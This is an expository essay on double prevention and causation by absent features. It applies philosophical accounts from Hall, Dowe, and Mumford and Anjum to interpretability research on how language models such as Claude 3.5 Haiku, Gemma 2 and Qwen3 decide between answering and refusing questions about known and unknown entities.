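# Double prevention, disinhibition and causation by absent features in neural networks

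## Features, inhibition and double prevention

Double prevention is a causal pattern in which one thing stops a second thing from preventing a third. Philosophers disagree about whether the first thing is then a cause of the third. The disagreement stems from an older puzzle about whether something that did not happen can be a cause. Artificial neural networks contain the same pattern. Some internal parts act only by suppressing other parts that would have inhibited something else, and some outputs depend on parts that stayed inactive. Anyone who wants to explain an output by its causes has to decide whether to count such parts among them.

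When a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in October 2024, for a one-word answer to which sport Michael Jordan plays, it answers "Basketball". When the user asks the same about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it apologises and says it can find no record of such a sports figure. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces the difference to an internal "can't answer" signal that is on by default when a user asks something, and that recognition of a famous name suppresses. On this account, recognising Jordan's name helps produce the answer by suppressing a signal that would otherwise prevent it. This raises the questions of whether the recognition is a cause of the answer, and whether the absence of recognition in Batkin's case is a cause of the apology. The arrangement is not universal, since *Geometry of Confabulation and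 Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports the reverse, with an attempted answer as the default.

### Activations, features and dictionaries

A language model takes in text as tokens (words, pieces of words, special characters) and produces new text one token at a time. It has layers of simple units between its input and output. An activation is the number a unit takes on one particular input. A weight is the number on a connection between two units, which is set in training and then stays the same for every input. Each unit multiplies every incoming activation by the weight on its connection, adds up the products, and passes the total through a nonlinear function. The usual textbook choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, total). A unit that receives activations of 2 and 3 over weights of 1 and −1 has a total of −1, so it outputs zero. It would also output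 zero if the total were −50, but the total would then have to rise much further to activate it.

The weight of −1 in that example is inhibitory, so more activity in the sender means less in the receiver. If the receiver was itself inhibiting something downstream, that inhibition weakens, which is called disinhibition.

Single units make poor items for an explanation, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have units, and to spread each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore look for features, meaning directions or learned units in the activations that respond to a pattern a person can recognise, such as a famous name. They find them by training an auxiliary network. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used the kind known as a sparse autoencoder. Write x for the list of activations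 at one point in the model. The autoencoder turns x into a much longer list a(x), with one entry for each feature, and then tries to rebuild the original:

x ≈ a(x) W + b

Each row of the matrix W is one feature's direction, and b is a constant. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the number of nonzero entries in a(x), so the autoencoder learns to describe each input x with only a few features. The full set of features is called the dictionary. Each feature has a threshold. If the feature's input is below the threshold, its activation is zero and the feature is inactive on x. Above the threshold, the activation equals the feature's input.

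Ferrando and colleagues found two features in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. One is active on "Michael Jordan", "San Francisco" and "12 Angry Men", and the other on "Michael Joordan", "Anthon" and "20 Angry Men". They labelled the first a known-entity feature and the second an unknown-entity feature. People choose such labels by reading the text on which a feature is active, and the labels can be too coarse.

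Anthropic's researchers used a transcoder, a relative of the autoencoder that learns to reproduce what a layer of units computes from its input instead of rebuilding the activations at one place. Their dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on method (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), reports that on the order of a hundred are active at any one token. Inactive features thus outnumber active ones by roughly 300,000 to one, so a theory that allows inactive features to be causes leaves many candidates to sort through.

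At the end of its computation, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit. Features raise some scores and lower others, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so a token can become the most probable because its own score rose or because another token's score fell. In the Batkin example, sports features were raising the scores of sport names throughout, but the apology scored higher.

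### Ablation and steering

Reading a network's activations does not show which of them affect its behavior. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare this to working out a word from the ripples made by letter blocks thrown into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might be able to do it, but that would not be evidence that the pond represents the word. To find out what a pattern of activity does, an experimenter has to change it and observe the effects.

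Two common ways to intervene on a model are ablation and steering. Ablation means setting a component's activity to zero, or to some reference value, and observing what changes. Steering means adding to a feature's activity, or fixing it at a chosen value, while the model runs. In symbols, x becomes x + αd, where d is the feature's direction and α sets how much is added; a negative α reduces the feature's activity. Lindsey and colleagues often set features to a negative multiple of their original activity. They call this "inhibiting" a feature, but it is steering by an experimenter and should not be confused with one feature inhibiting another when the model runs normally.

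### Preventing a preventer

On one common understanding, to prevent an event is to cause it not to happen. An omission is the non-occurrence of an event, cited as a cause or an effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) gives the example of Anna, who goes on vacation and does not water her plant, so it dies. Her failure to water it looks like an effect of the vacation and a cause of the death, but it is hard to count that failure as an event.

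In double prevention, A prevents B from preventing C. Skow (2023), in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, calls the question of whether A is then a cause of C "the problem of double prevention". Hall (2004), in *Two Concepts of Causation*, gives an example. Suzy is about to throw a rock at a window. Billy runs to stop her but trips over a tree root, so Suzy throws the rock and the window breaks. Billy would have stopped her if he had not tripped, so the breaking depends on the trip. But the trip did nothing to Suzy, the rock or the window, and Suzy never noticed Billy.

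Hall reports that when he informally asked people about a wartime example of such a case, their judgments varied quite a lot. A small change in the mechanism can also make it much easier to accept that one event caused the other. Suppose Pam releases a catch that was holding back the arm of a catapult, and the catapult throws a rock through a window. Pam too has only removed something that was preventing the throw, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is less comfortable to deny that she caused the window to shatter.

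Philosophers usually draw these cases as circles joined by lines, with an arrowhead for stimulation and a dot or small circle for inhibition. They call the circles neurons, a name Hall says is merely picturesque. The drawing is nearly literal for an artificial network, except that the neurons in these diagrams either fire or do not, while a feature can be active to different degrees. Another feature can therefore suppress it partially, which is sometimes enough to prevent its effect.

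### A toy circuit

An invented circuit with very few parts shows how. Let K be the activity of a known-entity feature and R the activity of a "can't answer" feature, with

R = max(0, 4 − 2K)

The 4 is the input R receives from any user's question, whoever the question is about. The −2 is the inhibitory weight from K to R. The apology's score is 2R, and the answer's score is 5. The model gives the response with the higher score. The answer's score comes from other features, such as those for sports, and K has no connection to it. All these numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy and are not measurements from Claude or Gemma.

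| K | R | Apology score (2R) | Answer score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 5 | apology |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 | tie |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | answer |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | answer |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | answer |

When K is 0, as it is for Batkin, R is 4 and the apology outscores the answer by 8 to 5. When K is 1, R is 4 − 2 = 2 and the apology's score drops to 4, so the answer scores one point higher even though R is still active. When K is 3, the sum inside the brackets is −2, which the threshold turns into 0, so R is inactive and the answer outscores the apology by 5 to 0.

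The output flips when the two scores are equal, 2(4 − 2K) = 5, which gives K = 0.75. R becomes inactive only when 4 − 2K = 0, at K = 2. Between those values, R is still active, but its score is below 5. A test that credits K only when R is inactive would miss K's effect on the output in this range.

The flip at K = 0.75 is sharp because the model always picks the option with the higher score. If it instead sampled its next token from the softmax probabilities, the change would be more gradual. With the apology and the answer as the only options, the answer's probability would rise from about 5% at K = 0 to about 73% at K = 1 and a little over 99% at K = 2. Increasing K beyond 2 has no effect.

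Ablating a feature may have no effect on a given input even when activating it would change the output. At K = 0 in the table, ablating R removes the apology's whole score, and the answer outscores it 5 to 0. At K = 3, ablating R changes nothing because R is already zero, but steering R up to 3 restores the apology, which outscores the answer 6 to 5.

K does not contribute to the answer's score, which is 5 in every row. But whether the model gives the answer still depends on K, because ablating K in the row where it is 1 raises R back to 4, and the model then apologizes instead. Hall calls this relation dependence and distinguishes it from production, in which a cause brings about its effect.

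Interventionists understand causes in terms of what would change under manipulation. As Millière and Buckner state the definition, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y, while all other variables stay fixed. In the toy circuit, which is not their example, K is a direct cause of R but not of the output. If R is held at 2 while K changes from 1 to 0, the scores remain 4 and 5, because K influences the output only through R. The definition of a direct cause leaves open whether this influence makes K an indirect cause of the answer or only something on which the answer depends.

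Unlike K, the features for Michael Jordan in a small 18-layer model also raise the score of "basketball" directly, as Ameisen and colleagues found. This is ordinary stimulation and raises no special puzzle. The toy circuit leaves this route out, so K can count as a cause only through inhibition.

At K = 1, the model would have apologised if K had been absent, yet K added nothing to the answer's score. Two people could therefore agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether K caused the answer.

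At K = 0 the circuit produces the apology, which it would not have done at K = 1. Is the absence of K a cause of the apology? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher David Armstrong, who held that omissions are not part of "the real driving force in nature". On his view, the constant push of 4 and R's own activity would cause the apology in the toy circuit, and the missing recognition would not.

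At K = 3, R's silence may also be a cause of the answer. Ameisen and colleagues come close to this view when they write that a feature's inactivity, where other features have suppressed it, may be key to a model's response. But it is hard to call silence a cause without qualification, because in the row for K = 1 the answer wins with R still at 2. The answer requires R to stay below 2.5, and silence is only one way for R to do that.

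## Do language models refuse by default?

The toy circuit refuses by default, meaning it apologises unless something stops it, such as recognition of a name. A network could instead try to answer every question unless a warning sign, such as an unfamiliar name, activates a refusal.

If a model refuses by default, recognising Michael Jordan prevents a refusal that would have prevented the answer, which is double prevention. If a model tries to answer by default, it can answer a question about Jordan without anything blocking a refusal, while an unfamiliar name prevents an answer directly, which is plain prevention. Four studies from 2024 to 2026 give conflicting evidence about which default real models have.

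### The circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

When a user asks in conversation, Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to guess which sport Michael Batkin plays. Lindsey and colleagues also gave it the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the markers that separate a human's turn from an assistant's, and it continued with "pickleball". Training on ordinary text encourages such guesses, since the name of a sport usually follows those words. Developers then train the model further, or fine-tune it, to discourage guessing when it responds as an assistant. Lindsey and colleagues therefore looked for a circuit that prevents the guess.

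Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the features active on a single prompt and the linear contribution each makes to later features and to the output. In the graph for the start of the Batkin apology, sports features raise the scores of sport names, and a group of "can't answer" features raises the score of the apology. The "can't answer" features get some of their input from features active across human-assistant conversations in general, and more from features for unfamiliar names. The unfamiliar-name features get their input from the tokens of "Michael Batkin" and from a feature for first names of any kind. Lindsey and colleagues infer that the unfamiliar-name features, like the "can't answer" group, are on by default, so any name activates them unless something suppresses them.

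Lindsey and colleagues describe the sports features as "outvoted". The "can't answer" features can keep a sport name from ranking first by supporting a different response more strongly, without inhibiting the sports features. This still counts as prevention, but a researcher who looked only for inhibitory connections into the sports features could miss it.

For the Jordan question, the researchers traced the "can't answer" features because a graph of active features would leave out any that had turned off. Those features were either inactive or weaker than they had been for Batkin. Features for Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" features.

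When Lindsey and colleagues steered the model by increasing the known-entity and known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model stopped apologising and named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited the known-answer features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes replied with a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball".

The same circuit can allow a wrong answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it apologised. Several known-entity and known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. The known-answer features were inactive for Batson. Strongly inhibiting the known-entity and known-answer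 features on the Karpathy question raised the "can't answer" activity and eventually produced a refusal.

A likely explanation is that the features respond to a familiar name even when the model lacks the particular fact. Recognition then removes the refusal, and the model answers with something it associates with the name. Karpathy is known for deep learning and the paper is famous in that field, so the guess was based on a real association, whereas pickleball had no particular connection to Batkin. A mechanism that checks only whether a name is familiar could stop the guess about Batkin but not the one about Karpathy. If recognition is a cause of the correct answer about Jordan, then by the same reasoning it is a cause of the false one about Karpathy.

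Two results fit this account less well. Activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question was not enough to produce a refusal, although the Batkin graph shows them contributing to the "can't answer" group. Recognition of Jordan may still have inhibited that group strongly enough to cancel the extra input, but the experiment does not establish this. The interventions also had to be very strong, compared with the features' ordinary activity, to have interesting effects. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism.

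Even in this model, refusal is the default only for certain requests in a certain format. The model guesses when given the bare sentence about Batkin, which in the toy circuit would correspond to removing most of the constant input of 4. Refusals of dangerous requests also work differently. For example, the model refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which give off a toxic gas when mixed. Features for particular dangers activate features for harmful requests in general, and these activate the refusal. This is ordinary stimulation, so a harmless request does not need to suppress anything to avoid this kind of refusal.

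### Known and unknown entities in Gemma 2

Ferrando and colleagues had found their two features in Gemma 2 a few months earlier by a different route. They collected basketball players, films, cities and songs, and tested what the model could recall about each one, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. For every feature they then computed a separation score at the last token of the name:

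separation = share of known entities on which the feature is active − share of unknown entities on which it is active

For example, a feature active on 90% of known players and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 for players. For the unknown-entity feature, they reversed the subtraction. They took each feature's lowest score across the four types of entity and picked the feature whose lowest score was highest. This favours features that respond to familiarity in general over features that respond to only one type of entity, such as famous films. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of randomly chosen tokens.

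They steered the chat version of the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, on 100 questions about unknown entities. Without steering, the model refused some of them. Increasing the unknown-entity feature raised refusals to almost 100% for every type of entity, while increasing the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly. In a separate test, they altered the model's weights so that no component could write to the unknown-entity feature's direction, which greatly reduced refusals. The effects were similar but smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B.

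This is nearly the reverse of the pattern in Claude, where increasing the recognition features released a guess and increasing the unfamiliar-name features did not produce a refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, increasing the unfamiliarity feature produced refusals almost every time, and increasing the recognition feature did little. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different dictionaries, prompts and steering strengths. Ferrando and colleagues also steered with a vector about twice as large as the model's own activations at that point. Still, the Gemma results are better evidence that a sign of unfamiliarity prevents answers than that recognition releases them.

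They also found a possible mechanism for that prevention. Attention heads are components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. In Gemma 2, early heads gather the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads copy the entity's attributes from there to the position where the answer begins. Two of these later heads, in layers 18 and 20, attend more to the name when the entity is known. Increasing the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention even to a famous name, and increasing the known-entity feature raised it.

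The unknown-entity feature can therefore stop an answer by promoting a refusal or by interfering with recall of the fact. Interfering with recall is closer to Billy stopping Suzy's throw than outvoting is, because it acts on the process that would have produced the answer. The known-entity feature seems to assist recall, so removing a refusal may not be the only way it affects an answer.

In the weight-altering test, Gemma refused less often when it lost its signal of unfamiliarity. Whether this means that Gemma attempts an answer by default depends on what normally activates the signal. If unusual combinations of tokens activate it, a refusal needs a positive trigger and attempting an answer is the default. If any name activates it and recognition switches it off, as Lindsey and colleagues infer for Claude, the signal is part of a default refusal. Steering each feature alone does not separate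 these possibilities, but ablating the known-entity feature and checking whether the unknown-entity feature rises would.

Another experiment weakly suggests that the default is to attempt an answer. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew an entity, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. However, a model could have different defaults for saying it knows an entity and for answering questions about that entity.

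### Early commitment and late abstention

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten chat models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). They used three collections of questions. The first contains questions with no definite answer, the second pairs questions with passages that do not answer them, and the third requires several steps of reasoning from a group of documents with one missing. Each collection also includes answerable questions for comparison.

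They measured each model's preference just before its first token of output, using what they call the commit-abstain margin:

Δ = highest score among tokens that begin an answer − highest score among tokens that begin an abstention

An abstention here is a reply such as "Unsure" or "Insufficient evidence". A margin of zero or more favors answering over abstaining. In the toy circuit, the margin would be 5 − 8 = −3 at K = 0 and 5 − 4 = +1 at K = 1. The sign of the margin matched the models' actual replies in 97.6% of cases.

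Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, the margin was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time on average. But on 27% of the unanswerable questions, the margin was still zero or higher, which favored answering. That share ranged from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

To find the components responsible, Nguyen and colleagues gave every attention head and every block of ordinary units a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. They left the model's weights alone and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued training in two separate runs, one with pressure to open every gate and the other with pressure to close every gate. The gates of irrelevant components moved with the pressure. The researchers called a component commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open despite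 the pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed despite the pressure to open. The two groups together made up a median of 5.2% of a model's components.

These labels can mislead. Training closes a gate when the component adds more to the margin on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this condition only compares the two kinds of question, so a component could meet it without pushing towards abstention at all. Their interventions are therefore better evidence than the labels of what the two groups do.

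Ablating the abstention-promoting components switched decisions from abstaining to answering in 17.1% of cases and the other way in 7.8%, as expected. Surprisingly, ablating the commitment-promoting components also made the models answer more, with 31.7% of decisions switching to answering and 3.4% to abstaining. It also made the margin less reliable for separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones. For Qwen 3.5 4B, this discrimination fell from 73% to 40%, which is below chance.

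The scoring favours answering, which weakens this as evidence that answering is the default that remains when the circuit is gone. The abstention set contains only tokens that begin certain phrases, and the commitment set contains every other token in the vocabulary. If ablation damages a model so badly that its highest-scoring token is nonsense, that token still counts as an answer in the margin.

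The order of the contributions more directly supports an early tendency to answer. On unanswerable questions, the contributions towards answering built up until about 80% of the way through the layers, whether the model eventually answered or abstained. They then turned sharply negative when the model abstained, but kept rising until about 90% of the way through before falling when it answered.

This looks like plain prevention, with late components stopping an answer that was already being produced. But the order does not establish whether refusal is the default, because a constant push towards refusal could also enter in the late layers, where recognition could suppress it. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether the commitment-promoting components inhibit the abstention-promoting ones.

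They also amplified each group by multiplying its output. Multiplying by up to 3 had roughly symmetrical effects:

| Components amplified | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Commitment-promoting | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstention-promoting | 19.7% | 41.5% |

At 10 times and above, the effects were no longer symmetric. Amplifying the commitment-promoting components almost eliminated refusals of answerable questions. Amplifying the abstention-promoting components left many unanswerable questions answered even at 1,000 times, where the result was almost the same as at 100 times. Each layer rescales the activations it receives to a standard size, so once a component's output is much larger than everything else, multiplying it further has almost no effect. Only the component's direction still matters, and for the abstention-promoting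 components it was not enough to guarantee abstention.

On this account, a hallucination can occur while a preventer is active but too weak. In the Karpathy case, by contrast, recognition weakened the preventer. In the toy circuit, this account would correspond to R = 2 with K = 0, which the equation for R does not allow because only K affects R. Both accounts can be true of one model, since they concern different questions. A question about Jordan can be unanswerable because a document is missing, and recognising his name would not help the model detect this.

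### Refusal on a cue in Qwen3-1.7B

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Vladimir Kazei argues that Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, tries to answer questions by default. He asked it 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after its supposed training cutoff. It refused 147, all about events after the cutoff. It refused none of the 153 questions about obscure facts, although it got 102 of them wrong. For example, when asked who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards, it confidently named the wrong actor.

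Lacking a fact was therefore not enough to make the model refuse. The refusals nearly always began with a phrase about the model's knowledge cutoff, and Kazei suggests that dates in the questions triggered them. If so, a date is an ordinary preventer of an answer.

This evidence does not rule out refusal by default. In the Karpathy example, a model can recognise the 1968 Academy Awards without having learned who won. If recognising the subject suppressed a default refusal, the model could still answer wrongly. To exclude this, Kazei would need to show that Qwen also attempts questions about names it does not recognise, or that its refusal features receive no constant input.

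His second piece of evidence comes from a dictionary of 32,768 features. One feature was active on every refusal and raised the scores of tokens for "as", the usual first word of a refusal. He steered with it on 30 questions the model had answered wrongly, and each time the most probable first token became one that opens a refusal. He found no comparable feature for wrong answers, only features for topics, phrasing and the format of an attempted answer. He concludes that the model's ordinary process for answering produces a wrong answer when the fact is missing, and that refusal is a special state with its own marker.

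Pushing wrong answers towards refusal turned only about a third of the full responses into refusals. The others began with refusal words and then answered anyway. Forcing the opening words without changing any activations produced about the same proportion of refusals, so the feature seems to control how a response starts more than whether the model withholds an answer. Pushing in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers, but this would happen whichever state was the default, since removing R releases the answer in the toy circuit too.

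The study has other limits. It is a preprint, and its models range from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. The search that found no marker for wrong answers used one dictionary after one layer, and that dictionary accounts for only about half of the variation in the activations it describes. Qwen3-1.7B graded its own answers, although its grades largely matched those of a second grader with web access. Nobody had verified the reference answers for 400 of the questions about later events, and an automated check found 22 with a wrong answer or a false premise and 43 that were ambiguous.

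Kazei contrasts Qwen with Llama 3.2 3B, which refused 97.5% of the questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly. He groups Llama with Claude and Gemma 2 as models that refuse by default. A high refusal rate does not establish this, because a model that attempts to answer by default but detects recent dates very reliably would refuse just as often. His suggestion that fine-tuning determines the default is plausible, because Meta's training of Llama 3 included a stage that generated refusals for questions the model had answered confidently and wrongly, and the published descriptions of Qwen3 and Gemma mention no such stage.

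### Which models show double prevention

The case for double prevention is strongest in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues traced how recognition features inhibit the "can't answer" features, and they changed the output by steering recognition in both directions. Their evidence comes from a handful of prompts and strong interventions, and it concerns questions about people in a conversational format.

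For Gemma 2, the evidence favours plain prevention by the unknown-entity feature. Recognising an entity may also remove a refusal in that model, but the slight effect of the known-entity feature is only weak evidence for this. Qwen3-1.7B also shows plain prevention, probably triggered by dates. For Llama 3.2 3B, the refusal rate is not enough to identify the mechanism. The ten models that Nguyen and colleagues tested show late prevention of an answer, but it is still unknown what might suppress the preventer.

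There is little evidence from larger models. Nguyen and colleagues also located the circuit in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 35B, and trained a small classifier on the contributions of the circuit's components. For the two larger models, the classifier was on average 6.3 percentage points more accurate than the models' own margins at predicting when to abstain. This supports the idea that such models also carry usable information about unanswerable questions, but it does not show whether they refuse by default. None of the four studies repeats the tracing of Claude 3.5 Haiku on a newer Claude model.

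The most informative experiment would ablate recognition on a question about a famous name. A second invented circuit shows why this does more than the steering described so far. Let U be 2 for an unfamiliar name and 0 for a famous one, and let

R = max(0, 2 + U − 2K)

The answer's score is again 5 and the apology's score is 2R. A question alone gives R an input of 2, which is too little for the apology to outscore the answer. This circuit therefore tries to answer by default and refuses when U signals an unfamiliar name. The table compares it with the original toy circuit, in which R = max(0, 4 − 2K). K is 0 for an unfamiliar name and 1 for a famous one unless an experimenter changes it.

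| Name and intervention | Apology score and output, refusal by default | Apology score and output, attempt by default |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, none | 8, apology | 8, apology |
| Famous, none | 4, answer | 0, answer |
| Unfamiliar, K raised to 1 | 4, answer | 4, answer |
| Famous, K forced to −1 | 12, apology | 8, apology |
| Famous, K ablated to 0 | 8, apology | 4, answer |

The two circuits give different outputs only in the last row. Raising K releases an answer in both, and forcing K below zero produces an apology in both, because the negative activity adds an input to R that no ordinary question supplies. The strength of the interventions on Claude therefore matters. Inhibiting its known-answer features came close to the experiment that would distinguish the two circuits, but a strong intervention may correspond to K = −1, and testing whether refusal is the default requires K = 0.

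In a real model, the experimenter would have to set the recognition features to their level on unfamiliar names, then record both the "can't answer" features and the output. The attention heads in Gemma suggest that ablating recognition might also impair recall, so the model could give a wrong answer without refusing. The unfamiliarity features should remain free to change, since recognition may be keeping them inactive. If the model refuses, a second run should ablate recognition again while holding the "can't answer" features at their original level. If the refusal then disappears, recognition had been preventing it through those features, and the model shows double prevention on that question.

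## The view that causes must produce their effects

In the toy circuit, K enables the answer by suppressing R, while the answer's score comes from other features. Some philosophers would accept this description and still deny that K caused the answer. On their view, a cause must produce its effect through a connected process, and removing an obstacle to that process does not count. Hall argues in detail that producing an effect and removing an obstacle to it are different relations, but he does not deny that double preventers are causes.

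### The bomber and the five theses

In Hall's main example, Suzy is flying a bomber towards a target and Billy is escorting her in a fighter. Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot Suzy down, and she bombs the target as planned. The bombing therefore depends on Billy's shot. But the fight takes place hundreds of miles from Suzy, who knows nothing about it, and it has no effect on her or her plane.

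People disagree about whether Billy's shot caused the bombing, so Hall tests the case against five theses about causation, each plausible on its own.

| Thesis | Content |
|---|---|
| Transitivity | Whatever causes one of an event's causes is also a cause of that event. |
| Locality | A chain of intermediate causes, with no gaps in space or time, links every cause to its effect. |
| Intrinsicness | The laws of nature and the internal character of a process fix which of its events cause which, whatever its surroundings. |
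| Dependence | If c and e are wholly distinct events, and e would not have occurred without c, then c is a cause of e. |
| Omissions | The failure of an event to occur can be a cause and can be an effect. |

Dependence makes Billy's shot a cause of the bombing. Hall argues that this verdict conflicts with locality, intrinsicness and transitivity.

The conflict with locality is the easiest to see, because nothing travels from the fight to Suzy's plane. Hall argues that omissions, such as Enemy's failure to approach and his failure to pull the trigger, don't fill this gap, because even if they have locations, these need not lie on Suzy's actual route. Had Enemy come near, she might have swerved, and the attack would then have happened somewhere she never went. So if Billy's shot is a cause, it acts at a distance, and so does any ordinary collision that prevents a second collision from preventing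 a third. Physicists treat action at a distance as a remarkable feature of some possible laws, so such ordinary events should not be examples of it.

To test intrinsicness, Hall adds that Enemy was waiting for orders when Billy shot him down. In one version, his base would have told him to attack the nearest target, which was Suzy, and in another it would have told him to come home. Billy's shot, Enemy's crash and Suzy's flight are exactly alike in the two versions, but the bombing depends on the shot only in the version with the order to attack. Anyone who wanted to keep both dependence and intrinsicness would have to count the officers' unsent orders, or the intentions behind them, among the causes of the bombing, which Hall finds ridiculous.

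Enemy's alarm clock illustrates the problem with transitivity. If it had not woken him, he would not have been flying and Billy would not have shot him down. If Billy had not shot him down, the bombing would not have happened, since Enemy was by then in the air. If dependence is sufficient for causation and causation is transitive, the alarm clock was a cause of the bombing, although it only created a threat to the bombing that Billy then removed.

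A network can have the same structure. Suppose the question alone gives R an input of 2, and a feature F adds 2 to that input but also raises K from 0 to 1, which subtracts 2. R is then 2 + 2 − 2 = 2, so the apology scores 4 and the answer wins with 5. Without K, R would be 4 and the apology would win with 8, so the answer depends on K, and K depends on F. If causation is transitive, F is therefore a cause of the answer, even though without F, R would still be 2 and the model would give the same answer.

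Hall argues against giving up the three theses that clash with dependence, because people who explain causation by dependence need those theses elsewhere. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Her throw causes the bottle to break, but the bottle would have broken without it. To explain why her throw is still a cause, a defender of dependence can appeal to locality, by pointing to the unbroken path of Suzy's rock, or to intrinsicness, by pointing out that the same throw would have been a cause if Billy had stayed at home. Saying that Suzy's throw determined exactly when and how the bottle broke does not help. Hall borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo in which Billy throws a "smart rock" that would have caused exactly the same break at the same moment if Suzy's throw had been any different.

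Omissions raise the same three problems. No path connects the absence of Enemy's attack to Suzy's plane either, and facts about the surroundings determine whether the bombing depends on that absence.

### Two concepts of causation

Hall keeps all five theses by dividing them between two relations. Production satisfies transitivity, locality and intrinsicness, and dependence satisfies the other two, dependence and omissions. Suzy's throw produces the breaking of the bottle, although the breaking does not depend on her throw. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, although his shot does not produce it. Hall thinks people rarely notice the difference because the two relations usually occur together.

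Hall also defines production, though he is much less confident of the definition than of the distinction itself. A set of events at one time is sufficient for a later event if the laws guarantee the later event given that the members of the set, and no other events, occur at that time. The set is minimally sufficient if no smaller part of it is sufficient. In simple circumstances there is only one minimally sufficient set, and its members produce the later event. When Billy fires, Suzy's flight is sufficient for the bombing, because if nothing else were happening, there would be no Enemy to stop her. Billy's shot is therefore not in the minimally sufficient set, so it does not help produce the bombing. For cases with backups, such as the two rocks, Hall compares the actual process with a matching one in which the backup is missing.

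Hall thinks production is the more central notion, but he still counts dependence as a kind of causation because it matters to explanation and decision. Nothing Billy can do will help produce the bombing, but whether it happens depends on what he does, and a rational pilot would act on that dependence.

The weakest part of Hall's argument is its grouping of the theses. He has shown that dependence and omissions each conflict with the other three, but not that those three belong together or that there are exactly two relations. He says the division is a working hypothesis.

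### Conserved quantities and causal powers

Phil Dowe goes further than Hall and reserves the word "causation" for physical connection. In *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, Dowe defines a causal process as the path through space and time of an object that has a conserved quantity, such as momentum. A causal interaction occurs where two such paths cross and the objects exchange some of that quantity. A thrown rock carries momentum to a window and gives some of it to the glass, so the throw causes the window to break. If nobody throws a rock, no process links the missing throw to the intact window.

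Dowe calls prevention, omission and their combinations "quasi-causation", and defines them by what would have been genuine causation. On his definition, A prevents B if A occurs, B does not, and some x occurs such that:

- A interacts causally with the process due to x, and
- if A had not occurred, x would have caused B.

In Dowe's example, someone prevents a terrorist attack by blowing up the terrorists' van. The explosion interacts with the terrorists' plan as they carry it out. But the attack never happens, so no process can run from the explosion to it.

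Omissions can be quasi-causes in a similar way. A's failure to occur quasi-causes B if some x causes B and A would have prevented B by interacting with x. In the toy circuit, the absence of recognition for Batkin would quasi-cause the apology, because the question's push on R causes the apology and K would have prevented it by counteracting that push.

Dowe does not base his argument on intuitions about examples. He lists claims that range from drowning someone by holding her head under water to saving a window by not throwing a rock at it, and expects readers to accept the earlier claims as causal and reject the later ones. Existing theories, including his own, do not divide the list in this way, so defenders of any theory must explain away some intuitions. He compares the situation to the time before Copernicus, when people would have said it was obvious that the sun rises.

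Stephen Mumford and Rani Lill Anjum give intuition a larger role. In *Double Prevention and Powers* (2009), they understand causation as the passing on of powers. A fire has the power to heat a body, and the hot body then has the power to heat something else. They discuss an example from the philosopher David Lewis in which billiard balls 1 and 2 collide. If they had not, ball 1 would have knocked ball 3 off course, and ball 3 would not have hit ball 4. Lewis accepts that the first collision is a cause of the later one between balls 3 and 4. Mumford and Anjum reply that ball 1 never exercised its power to deflect ball 3, and an unexercised power passes nothing on. They describe double prevention as "two failures of causation" and argue that these do not add up to a cause.

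They also list unwelcome consequences of Lewis's view. If the first collision is a cause, then causation can depend on the surroundings, as when an obstruction on the table would have stopped ball 1 anyway. It can also cross gaps, act at a distance, and involve absences. They take causation by absence more seriously than causation at a distance, but object that it would multiply causes endlessly. If a person is alive because there is no poison in her body, she is also alive because there is no tiger in the room and no nuclear explosion.

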